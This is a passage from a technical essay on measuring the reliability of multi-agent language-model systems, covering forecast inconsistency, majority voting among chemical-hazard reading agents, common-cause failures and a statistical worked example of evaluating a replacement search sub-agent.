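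Interventions such as those of Yu and colleagues show what an error does, because the two runs differ only in the altered text and its effects. They don't show how often such errors occur in practice, which a developer also needs to know to decide what to fix first. Suppose traces of the research assistant show an error in a shared source on 2% of tasks and an error by a single searcher on 20%. If the first lowers accuracy by 25 points when it occurs and the second by 3 points, they reduce overall accuracy by 0.02 × 25 = 0.5 points and 0.20 × 3 = 0.6 points, respectively. The milder error reduces it slightly more because it is ten times as common. This calculation assumes that the inserted errors resemble the natural ones, which the developer can check by comparing them with errors found in the traces.

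### When every part is reasonable and the whole is not

Some failures don't begin with an error by any one agent. *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites a finding from older safety research that accidents can arise from interactions between components that all work as designed. In *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, Kotawala (2026) measured a simple version of this problem in forecasts.

In one example, a system had to forecast which sector would produce the largest stock market debut by a US AI start-up in 2026. It asked four specialists about one sector each: infrastructure, model developers, applications and everything else. Exactly one of the four outcomes will occur, so the probabilities should add up to 1, but the specialists' answers added up to 2.50. No specialist saw the other questions, so none could notice the problem. If the system bought a ticket on each outcome at its own estimates,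 with the winning ticket paying $1, it would spend $2.50 and get back $1.

Kotawala measures the inconsistency as the distance from the system's answers to the nearest set of answers that fit together. If m probabilities should add up to 1 but add up to s, and the correction makes none of them negative, that distance is

|s − 1| / √m.

For the four specialists, it is 1.5/2, or 0.75. The nearest consistent answer subtracts the same amount, 1.5/4 = 0.375, from each probability.

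In the main experiment, Kotawala randomly assigned related questions to four models, 1,876 times in all. The answers were inconsistent in 94% of cases where the probabilities had to add up to 1, and in 33% to 66% of cases with other logical relationships. These percentages count even tiny discrepancies, and separate estimates will almost never add up to exactly 1. With newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the 94% figure rose to 97.8%, but the inconsistencies were smaller, with the average distance falling from 0.118 to 0.072.

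Using one model for every question doesn't remove the inconsistency either. When four separate runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the questions, 22% to 60% of it remained, depending on the type of relationship. When each specialist saw the full list of outcomes, the rule about the total and the other specialists' estimates, the average distance across 20 sets of questions fell from 0.519 to 0.298, but all 20 sets were still inconsistent.

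An orchestrator can do more because it sees all the answers. When a language model combined the estimates, the average distance on 100 sets of questions fell from 0.214 to 0.028, although seven sets got worse. A planner that used a strong reasoning model and could question the specialists again removed every inconsistency in 200 tests, but it needed almost seven calls per outcome. Ordinary software can do the same with one call per outcome by applying the subtraction above. This makes the probabilities consistent but not necessarily correct, and it works only if someone has specified how the questions are related. Nobody has done that for a research report whose claims depend on one another in dozens of unstated ways.

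## Three agents and a vote: from evidence about parts to a claim about the system

When several agents answer the same question, ordinary software can combine their answers by majority vote. A developer who has tested each agent separately may want to calculate how reliable the vote will be. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) tried this in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, using a system that looks up the official hazard statements for a chemical.

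The European Chemicals Agency lists these statements on its website as codes. One agent finds the page for a substance, another turns the page into images, and a third reads the images and returns the codes. The study tested only the third agent, on saved copies of the pages for nine substances, including acetone, nicotine and paracetamol. An answer counted as correct only if it contained exactly the codes in the official record.

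Three models read each page ten times. Two were commercial models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The third was Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model of the kind that companies run on their own computers. None of them failed on the two substances that have a single hazard statement. On the seven substances with two or more, GPT-5-mini failed in 0 of 70 runs, Gemini in 7 of 69 and Qwen in 30 of 70. (Server errors cost Gemini three answers, one of them on these harder substances.)

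A program then kept every code that at least two of the three models had reported. This vote gave the wrong answer in one of the 70 harder runs.

### About three failures expected from shared errors, none observed

Because GPT-5-mini never failed, the vote should go wrong only when Gemini and Qwen fail together. If they fail independently, the chance of that is 0.101 × 0.429, or about 4%, so we would expect it in about three of the 70 runs. They never failed on the same run. The one wrong vote occurred because Gemini's answer was missing.

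The failures fell on too few substances to show that the two models have different weaknesses. Qwen failed all ten runs on each of three substances and none on the other four. All seven of Gemini's failures came from one substance, which was not one of Qwen's three. If the substance Gemini failed on were equally likely to be any of the seven, the probability that it would not be one of Qwen's three is 4/7.

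If it had been one of Qwen's three, the vote would have failed in seven of the 70 runs, or 10%. Joint failures could therefore have spoiled none of the votes or about 10% of them, depending on a single substance. The 4% estimate is the weighted average of these two possibilities (3/7 × 10%). As with the chains of steps, the covariance between the agents' results matters, but seven substances are too few to estimate it.

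### Why each agent gets a range

GPT-5-mini had no failures in 70 runs, but it could still fail in future runs. To estimate its failure probability, Tunctürk and colleagues use Bayesian statistics, which combines the test results with a prior, an assumption made before testing about which failure rates are plausible. People can reasonably disagree about the prior, and when there are few results, the choice of prior affects the estimate. The researchers therefore repeat the calculation with many priors and report the lowest and highest estimates.

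They take this approach from HIP-LLM, a method for assessing single models that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2026) present in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. Their introductory example is a coin that lands heads three times in ten tosses. A prior can work like a few imaginary tosses added to the real ones. With α imaginary heads and β imaginary tails, the estimated chance of heads is

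(3 + α) / (10 + α + β).

If α and β can each be anything from 1 to 3, the estimate ranges from 4/14 to 6/14, or 29% to 43%. The paper gives 31% to 38%, which is too narrow. With 300 heads in 1,000 tosses, the same priors would give a range of only 30.0% to 30.2%.

This range covers disagreement about the prior but not chance variation in the tosses. A fair coin gives three heads or fewer in ten tosses about 17% of the time, yet 50% lies well outside the range of 29% to 43%. The same thing happened when Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested HIP-LLM on simulated data with a true reliability of 58.6%. In the smaller sample, even with the correct mix of tasks, their central estimates ranged from 57.4% to 58.2%, below the true value. A wider interval of 54.5% to 61.0%, which also allowed for sampling variation, included it.

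Tunctürk and colleagues report the narrower kind of range and state that it excludes sampling uncertainty. For GPT-5-mini on the harder substances, that range is 0.03% to 2.6%, whereas the usual 95% upper limit after no failures in 70 independent runs is about 4%.

HIP-LLM also lets results on one kind of task influence the estimates for another. GPT-5-mini and Qwen both passed all 20 runs on the two easier substances, but the top of the range there is 7.6% for GPT-5-mini and 13.7% for Qwen, because Qwen failed so often on the harder ones. Sharing results this way is reasonable if both groups of substances test the same skill, but it means that Qwen's 13.7% comes from the prior and from its failures on the harder substances.

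### The mix of inputs in real use

A system's failure rate depends on what people ask it to do. Software engineers describe this with an operational profile, a list of the kinds of input a system will receive and how often each occurs. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) describes a way to build one. In later training slides, Musa (1999) gives part of a profile for a phone-forwarding system, in which fax calls make up 15% of the work.

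Which model is better can depend on the profile, or mix of questions. In the main results table of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues' paper, GPT-4o answered 90.9% of one set of reading questions correctly and 55.2% of a harder set. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0%. If nine in ten questions came from the easier set, GPT-4o would score 87% overall and Claude 89%. If nine in ten came from the harder set, GPT-4o would score 59% and Claude 85%. The paper's description of its graphs gives a different ranking on the harder set, so the example is better evidence that the mix matters than that Claude is the better choice.

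For the chemical system, Tunctürk and colleagues assumed that 20% of the substances would have one hazard statement and 80% would have more. The overall failure rate is then

0.2 × rate on single-statement substances + 0.8 × rate on the others.

They had no records of real use, but with such records their method would also give a range for each share. If m of M recorded inputs are of one kind, and the prior counts as much as s further inputs, that kind's share lies between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s). For example, if 10 of 50 recorded inputs are single-statement substances and s = 2, the range is 19% to 23%.

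Uncertainty about the mix of substances mattered less here than uncertainty about the agents. When the researchers let the share of single-statement substances vary from 5% to 35%, the range for the vote widened from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points.

A company would have trouble using this profile, because the number of hazard statements is part of the answer the system is supposed to find. The company would have to sort incoming substances by something it knows in advance. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest molecular size, but they did not test whether size predicts difficulty.

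Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also warn that HIP-LLM assumes that tasks are separate, so it doesn't suit agents that carry memory from one task to the next. A developer can avoid this problem by treating a whole interaction as one trial, as the chemical study does by counting each substance as one complete input.

### When a vote beats the best agent

Let a, b and c be the failure probabilities of the three agents. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same input is

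F = ab + ac + bc − 2abc.

The voter, meaning whatever combines the answers, can also fail. If it does so with probability v, the whole system fails with probability

v + (1 − v)F.

Adding agents can reduce F, but the system's failure rate cannot fall below v. Tunctürk and colleagues set v to 0.1% in their main calculation. With the highest estimates for the harder substances (2.6%, 12.9% and 43.7%), F is 6.8% and the system's failure rate is 6.9%.

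The formula slightly underestimates the system's reliability because the program votes on each code separately. If one model omits one code and another model omits a different one, both codes still get two votes. This made no difference to the errors in the study. Gemini returned no codes when it failed, and Qwen always left one out, so if both had failed together, the vote would have lost a code.

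The table shows the estimated failure rates for the assumed mix of substances.

| System | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Vote, calculated from the three agents | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Vote, estimated from its own results | 1.2% to 5.0% |

The vote is far better than Qwen and better than Gemini, but not clearly better than GPT-5-mini. Setting F equal to a and solving gives the failure rate at which the best agent and a perfectly counted vote are equally good:

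a = bc / (1 − b − c + 2bc).

Given Gemini's and Qwen's observed failure rates on the harder substances, GPT-5-mini would have to fail more than about 8% of the time before a vote with the other two did better than GPT-5-mini alone. If a second model as good as Gemini replaced Qwen, that threshold would drop to about 1.3%. A developer who wants a useful vote should therefore look for a better third agent before adding a fourth or fifth.

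The vote is more attractive to a developer who doesn't know which agent is best. Picking one of the three at random would give an average failure rate of about 18% on the harder substances, compared with about 1.4% (one failure in 70) for the vote. Once the developer has test results, however, the vote should be compared with the best single agent, as Tunctürk and colleagues say.

They also calculate the chance that a system gets the next ten substances all right, which is 53% to 70% for the vote and 69% to 99.5% for GPT-5-mini. Unlike pass^10, this figure is for ten different inputs drawn from the expected mix.

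### When the voter fails

If the voter failed 5% of the time, the system's estimated failure rate would rise to between 8.3% and 10.8%. That is close to the range for Gemini alone, so most of the benefit over Gemini would disappear. A short program that counts codes is unlikely to fail this often, but a language model that merges the answers might. The study didn't measure the voter's failure rate, so both the 0.1% and the 5% are assumptions.

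The formula does not account for what caused the only wrong vote. In one run on acetone, a server error removed Gemini's answer, and the program then required the two remaining models to agree. Qwen had omitted a code that GPT-5-mini had reported correctly, so the program dropped the code. If this fallback rule counts as part of the voter, the voter failed once in 90 votes (1.1%), eleven times the assumed rate.

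With only two answers left, one mistake can make the result wrong. Keeping every code that either model reported would have given the right answer for acetone, but it could add false hazards for other chemicals. The system could also ask Gemini again later. A developer should test such rules by deliberately removing one agent's answer at a time.

Tunctürk and colleagues suggest sending disagreements to a person, but they didn't test this. On their harder substances, one of the models was wrong in 37 of the 70 runs, so a reviewer who checked every disagreement would see more than half of the runs. GPT-5-mini answered all 37 correctly, and replacing Qwen would save most of the reviewer's work.

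### Failures with a common cause

The calculation so far assumes that the agents fail independently. To allow for common-cause failures, Tunctürk and colleagues adapt the beta-factor model, in which a fixed share of each component's failures affects every copy at once. According to Rausand and Lundteigen's teaching slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, K. N. Fleming introduced the model in 1975, and it may be the most widely used approach across industries. For industrial safety equipment, engineers can estimate the share with a 37-question checklist that covers topics such as physical separation and staff training. For sensors, the estimate is between 1% and 10%.

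Tunctürk and colleagues have no measured value for language models, so they try shares from 0 to 100%. If γ is the share and θ is the failure probability of the best agent, all three agents fail together with probability

θ_c = γθ.

An agent with total failure probability q also fails independently with probability (q − θ_c)/(1 − θ_c), and the formula for F applies to these independent failures.

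Raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the top of the vote's range only from 6.2% to 7.2%. The increase is small because the adjustment limits common failures to the failure rate of the best agent, and GPT-5-mini almost never failed. γ doesn't cover the main danger to this vote, which is that Gemini and Qwen fail together while GPT-5-mini is right. If Qwen failed every time Gemini did, the vote would fail at least as often as Gemini alone, which fails 8% to 13% of the time.

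Rausand and Lundteigen point to a related weakness of the beta-factor model, which was originally for identical components and can give unrealistic results when failure rates differ widely. A better adjustment for this system would have a separate term for each pair of agents, but estimating those terms would take many more substances.

The voters also share their input. If the first agent in the pipeline opened the page for the wrong chemical, all three models could read it correctly and agree on the wrong codes. Errors in a shared source did by far the most damage in Yu and colleagues' injection tests. The chemical study avoids such errors by giving the models saved copies of the correct pages, so its results apply only to the reading step of the pipeline.

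### Independent programmers make the same mistakes

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote of their outputs. Engineers hoped that programs written independently would also fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested that hope in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers ran each program on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and the other 21 were right more than 99% of the time. But several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight of the 27 failed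 together.

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already explained why this could happen. Some inputs are harder than others for programmers in general. If a share y of all possible programs fails on an input, at least two of three randomly chosen programs fail on it with probability 3y² − 2y³. The system's failure rate is the average of this probability over the inputs it receives. The programs fail independently only if y is the same for every input, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in practice.

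They give an invented example in which the average program fails on one input in 5,000. If the programs failed independently, a vote among five would fail less than once in a billion inputs. When some inputs are harder than others, reaching that rate takes 17 programs. Voting can also increase failures. On inputs where 60% of programs fail, a vote of three fails 65% of the time, and larger votes fail more often.

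The chemical study allows for voter failure, which Eckhardt and Lee's model excludes by assuming a perfect voter. But their model handles shared difficulty better than a single γ does, because it lets the chance of a joint failure vary from input to input.

### A vote of fifteen models

Language models from different companies can still make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. As with the chemicals, a majority vote of all 15 scored higher (84.3%) than the average model (about 75%) but lower than the best one, Gemini 3.1 Pro (90.5%).

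If each model had a 75% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. But models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Some agreement is inevitable with only three wrong options, but this much suggests that most models tend to choose certain wrong answers. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote cannot select the correct answer when only a minority of models choose it.

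A formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) helps to show why adding voters has limited value. It implies that if N equally accurate agents have an average correlation of ρ between their results, their average is only as steady as that of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With a correlation of 0.3, 15 agents are worth about three independent ones, and no number of agents is worth more than 3.3.

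Choosing stronger models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models, and among models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. The stronger models still make fewer mistakes, so they may well be the better voters. A developer has to measure how often they fail together, because that can't be worked out from their individual accuracy.

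### Nine substances are not ninety cases

The chemical study calculates its ranges as if every run were a separate case. That is clearly wrong for Qwen, which either passed all ten runs or failed all ten on each of the harder substances. Its intraclass correlation there is 1, so the nine extra runs per substance add no information about how it would do on a new one. Tunctürk and colleagues acknowledge this and say their 267 usable answers are worth between 9 and 267 independent ones.

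They also repeated the analysis with each substance counted as a single case. A model failed a substance if most of its runs on it were wrong. Of the seven harder substances, GPT-5-mini failed none, Gemini failed one and Qwen failed three. The ranges became much wider.

| System | Each run as a case | Each substance as a case |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0.05% to 3.6% | 0.4% to 33.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 8.2% to 12.6% | 11.9% to 41.8% |
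| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 33.9% to 37.7% | 32.7% to 56.4% |
| Vote, calculated from the three agents | 3.6% to 6.2% | 4.8% to 40.7% |

The order is the same, but the range for the vote now overlaps almost completely with the range for GPT-5-mini. The study therefore doesn't show which would do better on other chemicals. The nine substances were also not a random sample, and most are well known. The models may have reproduced some classifications from their training data instead of extracting them from the page, which would make the task easier than for obscure chemicals.

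The method also hasn't predicted anything new yet. The calculated range for the vote, 3.6% to 6.2%, overlaps with the range from the vote's own results, 1.2% to 5.0%, but both come from the same runs. The causes of failure also differ. In the calculation, most failures come from Gemini and Qwen making mistakes together, which never happened. The one real failure came from a fallback rule that the calculation omits.

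A proper test would estimate the agents' failure rates on one set of substances, use them to calculate a range for the vote, and then run the vote on a different set. The 270 calls in this study would have been enough for all three models to read 90 substances once each, or 45 substances twice to keep some check on consistency.

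## Deciding whether to replace one sub-agent: a worked evaluation

Anyone deciding whether to replace one sub-agent has to choose between testing more tasks and repeating the same ones. Suppose the developers of the research assistant are considering a new searcher. The figures for the assistant in this section are invented, but those from named studies are real.

### What result would justify the switch

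The new searcher adds 3 cents to the cost of each answer. When the assistant gets an answer wrong, correcting it takes about $3 worth of someone's time. The switch therefore pays for itself if the success rate rises by 0.03/3, or 1 percentage point.

The developers write down a decision rule before they run anything. They will switch to the new searcher if the whole 95% interval for the gain lies above 1 point, and keep the old one if the whole interval lies below 1 point. If the interval includes 1 point, they reach no verdict. Jarmak recommends allowing for that outcome and setting the threshold in advance, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the result.

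If the new searcher were cheaper, the developers might accept a small loss of accuracy, say 2 points. They would need the whole interval to lie above −2. Finding no statistically significant difference would not be enough, because a small test can easily miss a large loss.

Many published comparisons do not report the interval needed to apply such a rule. Zhang and Chang (2026), in *Component Replacement in LLM Agents*, examined 33 comparisons in which agents carried out whole tasks with and without a replaced component. Only 14 reported the uncertainty of the difference itself. They selected these comparisons for close study, so the share may not be typical of the field.

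### Three hundred tasks or seventy-five

In earlier tests, the assistant succeeded on about 67% of runs, with a between-task variance (b) of 0.12 and a within-task variance (w) of 0.10. If n tasks each get T runs, then

variance of the average score = b/n + w/(nT).

The first term comes from the choice of tasks and the second from luck in the runs. The developers can afford 1,200 runs with each searcher, so the second term is 0.10/1,200 however they divide them. Only the number of tasks matters:

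300 tasks, 4 runs each: √(0.12/300 + 0.10/1,200) = 2.2 points

75 tasks, 16 runs each: √(0.12/75 + 0.10/1,200) = 4.1 points.

Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that evaluators should use all available tasks before adding runs. Running 1,200 different tasks once each would reduce the standard error to 1.4 points.

That advice leaves out the cost of writing tasks. If preparing one task costs as much as C runs, the total cost is n(C + T). The number of runs per task that gives the smallest variance for a given cost is then

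T = √(Cw/b).

If writing and checking a task costs as much as running it 20 times, T is √(20 × 0.10/0.12), or about 4. The developers therefore choose 300 tasks with four runs each.

They have to average the four runs of each task before calculating the error. Treating all 1,200 runs as independent would give an error of 1.4 points instead of 2.2, a mistake that Miller (2024) warns against in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Tasks can also come in groups, such as several questions that rely on the same encyclopedia article, and each group should then count as one unit. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error.

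The questions should resemble those that users ask, including the easy ones. Terminal-Bench 4.0 dropped two tasks that the latest models solved every time, because those tasks no longer distinguished between models. But a team that wants to know how often its users get a right answer should keep such tasks.

### Giving both searchers the same tasks

Suppose the assistant succeeds on 72% of runs with the new searcher, with a between-task variance of 0.11 and a within-task variance of 0.09. If each searcher had its own set of 300 tasks, the standard error of the gain would be

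√((0.12 + 0.11)/300 + (0.10 + 0.09)/1,200) = 3.0 points.

The interval for the 5-point gain would run from −1.0 to 11.0, which is no verdict.

If both searchers get the same tasks, much of the uncertainty cancels, because a question about an obscure emperor is hard for both. The developers subtract the old searcher's success rate from the new one's on each task and then average the differences. Let D be the variance of the true differences between tasks:

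D = 0.12 + 0.11 − 2 × (covariance of the two success rates).

With a covariance of 0.095, D is 0.04, and the standard error of the gain falls to

√(0.04/300 + 0.19/1,200) = 1.7 points.

The interval now runs from 1.7 to 8.3, entirely above the 1-point threshold, so the result favours the switch. The developers can calculate the standard error without estimating D by dividing the standard deviation of the 300 observed differences, about 0.30, by √300.

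The table shows the standard errors for three ways of using 1,200 runs per searcher.

| Tasks × runs | Old searcher's score | Gain, different tasks | Gain, same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 × 1 | 1.4 points | 1.9 points | 1.4 points |
| 300 × 4 | 2.2 points | 3.0 points | 1.7 points |
| 75 × 16 | 4.1 points | 5.7 points | 2.6 points |

These errors include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Without that uncertainty, the error with 300 tasks is 1.3 points, but this figure applies only to those same 300 tasks. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, calls success on similar tasks "generalized accuracy" and success on the fixed list "benchmark accuracy".

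Even with pairing, the test often misses small gains. The true gain has to exceed the threshold by 2.8 standard errors, for a total of about 5.8 points, to have an 80% chance of meeting the rule. A true gain of 3 points would make the switch worthwhile but would meet the rule only about one time in five.

With a single run per task, a simpler test is available. McNemar's test uses only the tasks on which the searchers differ. If the new searcher alone succeeds on x tasks and the old one alone on y, the test statistic is

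(|x − y| − 1)² / (x + y),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose that on 100 tasks the new searcher alone succeeds on 14 and the old one alone on 9. The gain is again 5 points, but the statistic is 16/23, or 0.7, so chance could easily explain it.

### When more runs are worth having

Pairing also makes extra runs more useful, because more than half of the variance of the paired gain comes from random variation between runs. By contrast, most of the uncertainty in the old searcher's score comes from the choice of tasks. Wang found the same pattern in many comparisons of language models. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the choice of questions typically contributed less than half as much error as random variation between runs.

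If the developers run out of tasks, they can still make the estimate more precise by repeating the ones they have. With eight runs of each task instead of four, the standard error of the gain would fall from 1.7 to 1.5 points, but repeating the same tasks could never bring it below 1.2. The job-search company Indeed (2026) recommends three to five runs per input if they are affordable, and a pilot to see whether the extra runs help enough to justify their cost.

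Measuring repeatability also takes more runs, because four runs per task aren't enough to estimate pass^5. The developers could choose 100 of their tasks at random and run each ten times.

### Which sub-agent causes the variation

A within-task variance of 0.10 means two runs of the same question disagree 20% of the time. To find out whether the searcher or the writer causes the disagreement, the developers take 100 tasks and, for each one, save four sets of notes that the old searcher produced from the same plan. They then run the writer three times on each set.

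For the question about Emperor Wu and Caesar, suppose the writer succeeds all three times on each of the first two sets of notes, never on the third and twice on the fourth. Success depends mostly on which notes the writer receives, so the searcher seems to be the main cause of the variation. The formulas for estimating ICC can measure how much success depends on the notes, with sets of notes in place of tasks.

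Only the fourth set gave mixed results. Its variance over three runs is 3/2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 0.33. The writer variance is the average over all four sets, which is 0.08. The four success rates (1, 1, 0 and 2/3) have a variance of 0.22. Subtracting 0.08/3 leaves a searcher variance of about 0.19.

One task gives only a rough estimate, so the developers average both variances over all 100 tasks. Suppose they get 0.07 for the searcher and 0.03 for the writer. A perfectly consistent writer would then remove at most 30% of the within-task variance, so the searcher is the better place to start.

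The split shows where randomness enters, which isn't always where the fault lies. A writer may give different answers because the notes it receives are unclear, in which case clearer notes would make it more consistent. A searcher that finds the wrong emperor every time adds nothing to the within-task variance. The writer's share also includes any inconsistency in the scorer. The developers can separate this out by scoring the same answers several times.

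In the live assistant, the writer can request another search. If the developers allow this during the test, variation in the new search will be counted as the writer's. If they block it, they are testing a slightly different system. Either choice can be useful, but the report should state which one they made.

### A better searcher in the same system

When the developers test the searchers alone, the new one finds the right facts on 90% of tasks and the old one on 80%. With the new searcher, the complete assistant's score rises by only 5 points. Part of the reason is a new template for the searcher's notes, which has a field for the year but none for BC or AD. Emperor Wu was born in 156 BC and Caesar in 100 BC, but the writer receives only "156" and "100" and concludes that Caesar was older. The test of the searcher alone accepted "156" as correct.

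Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025) report a more serious case in *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*. They split the diagnosis of abdominal pain into three jobs, which were ordering tests, interpreting laboratory results and naming the disease. They used 1,190 real patient cases to choose the best of eight models for each job. On another 1,190 cases, the system built from these three models made the right diagnosis 67.7% of the time, compared with 77.4% for one of the best other multi-agent systems.

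Comparing the system with a top performer exaggerates the loss, but it also beat only two of the 25 other multi-agent systems on diagnosis. The way Bedi and colleagues chose its models may explain much of this weak result. They chose the model for ordering tests by the number of recommended kinds of test it covered divided by the number of tests it ordered, and this ratio had almost no correlation with correct diagnosis. They chose the diagnostician from models that had gathered their own information, so its score was weak evidence of how well it would work with another model's choices.

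The effects of several changes may not add up either. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) describes adding four improved components to a coding agent. Three of them raised its score when each was added alone, and those gains sum to 11.1 points, but all four together raised it by only 7.3. Several of the components made the agent check its work before finishing, so combining them led to redundant checks. The benchmark has fewer than 100 tasks, so chance may explain part of the gap.

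Removing one part at a time can also mislead in the opposite direction. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) studied agents that operate phones and found that dividing the work among several agents had a large effect. Removing any one of the other mechanisms had no significant effect, yet together they added 11.7 points. A developer who only tested removing them one at a time might have discarded all of those mechanisms.

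A successful switch also doesn't show which part of the change helped. If the old searcher with the new template scores 70%, the template accounts for 3 points of the 5-point gain, and the developers could adopt it without replacing the searcher. But if the new searcher with the old template scores 71%, the searcher seems to account for 4 points and the template for only 1. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because the gains from the two changes overlap.

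Zhang and Chang describe a real example in which a monitor warned an agent about faults and gave it information for recovering from them. Giving the same number of warnings at other times made no detectable difference, so the benefit seemed to come from the recovery information rather than the timing. Improving fault detection might therefore have been the wrong thing to work on.

### Failures outside the agent

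Of the 1,200 runs with the old searcher, 12 ended in infrastructure failures. With the new one, 48 of 1,200 did, mostly because its search provider rejected requests at busy times. If these runs count as failures, the success rates are 67.0% and 72.0%, as given above. If they are excluded, the rates are 804/1,188 = 67.7% and 864/1,152 = 75.0%, and the gain rises from 5.0 to 7.3 points.

The developers should publish both pairs of figures and base their decision on the first pair. The second pair gives a rough idea of what they could gain by finding a more dependable provider.

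Leaving out failed runs can make an agent look more reliable than it is if the agent caused the failures. For example, a searcher that keeps repeating the same query may run out of time without any outage. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) identifies infrastructure failures from evidence such as exhausted credit, a dead test environment or a run with no tool calls. The developers could use similar rules and count a timeout as the agent's failure unless the logs show an outage.

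Time and resource limits can also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a 6-point difference on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the most and least generous allocations of computing resources. Terminal-Bench now allows eight hours for every task, so leading models rarely time out. That limit is reasonable for measuring what a model can do, but an assistant whose users wait two minutes should be tested with a two-minute limit.

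### Intervals that are too narrow

The budget formula treats repeated runs of a task as independent, with the same probability of success p, so the number of successes in T runs follows a binomial distribution with variance Tp(1 − p). Real results can vary more than this, which is called overdispersion. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek (2026) found overdispersion in both a mathematics contest and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents. Accounting for it hardly changed the ranking of the agents, but the usual methods had substantially understated the uncertainty.

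*HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can rediscover known security flaws, reports the same pattern. Both studies predict results from each agent's overall ability and each task's difficulty. The extra variation could therefore mean that repeated runs share some influence, or only that some agents are unusually good at particular tasks.

The developers can look for shared influences by spreading the runs over several days. If two runs of a question agree more often when they are done on the same day, the search index or the provider's servers may be affecting both. The standard error from the 300 task differences already allows for this agreement, because each task contributes only one number.

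The standard error of 1.7 points doesn't account for changes that affect every task at once. Suppose conditions on a given day shift the assistant's success rate by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the developers test the old searcher on Monday and the new one on Tuesday, the standard error of the gain rises to √(1.7² + 2 × 1.5²) = 2.7 points. Alternating between the searchers throughout each day would remove most of this extra error.

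They can also compare the old searcher with itself, using two separate batches of runs. The true difference is zero, so a clear difference between the batches suggests a fault in the test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes this kind of check.

Small samples need a stricter threshold for significance. The usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors works reasonably well for 300 tasks, but Wang cites evidence that such methods become unreliable below a few hundred. In Jarmak's comparison on five tasks, the difference was 2.41 standard errors, but with so few tasks it had to exceed 2.78 to be significant.

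### Errors in the scoring

A language model judges the assistant's answers, and its mistakes can make a real gain look smaller. Suppose it accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If p is the true success rate, the measured rate is

0.95p + 0.10(1 − p) = 0.10 + 0.85p.

A true gain of 6 points would then appear as about 5. The error is more serious if it favours one searcher. For example, the judge may be more likely to accept a wrong answer that cites many pages, and the new searcher may supply more pages to cite. The developers should therefore have people mark a sample of answers without knowing which searcher produced them.

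Asking the same judge again is a poor substitute. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that repeated verdicts were strongly correlated. On one dataset, intervals that treated the verdicts as independent were about one-twelfth as wide as intervals that allowed for the correlation.

The choice of judge and the wording of its instructions also add uncertainty. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that ignoring this uncertainty made standard errors 53% to 70% too small in two applications. The developers could rescore a few hundred saved answers with a second judge and reworded instructions to see whether the gain persists. This would cost little because they wouldn't have to run the assistant again.

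### No severe failures in 1,200 runs

The developers call a failure severe if the assistant confidently states a wrong fact and supports it with an invented source. They find no such failure in the 1,200 runs with the new searcher. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

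The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 1,200 independent trials, the limit is 0.25%. But the same question may trigger the same severe failure every time. The four runs of each task then count as only one trial, and the limit rises to 3/300, or 1%. If the assistant answers 10,000 questions a month, the test can't rule out 100 severe failures a month.

The old searcher led to five severe failures, all on two of the tasks, and the new searcher led to none. The new searcher looks safer, but a difference of two tasks is too little evidence to show that it is. Showing that the rate of severe failures is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 different tasks without one. The developers could look for severe failures more efficiently with a separate set of difficult questions, such as those about people who share a name, but the rate on that set would not apply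 to ordinary use.

### The published result

The summary table of the developers' report might look like this, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Measure | Old searcher | New searcher |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, all runs | 67.0% (63 to 71) | 72.0% (68 to 76) |
| Gain on the same tasks | | 5.0 points (1.7 to 8.3) |
| Infrastructure failures | 12 of 1,200 | 48 of 1,200 |
| Success rate without infrastructure failures | 67.7% | 75.0% |
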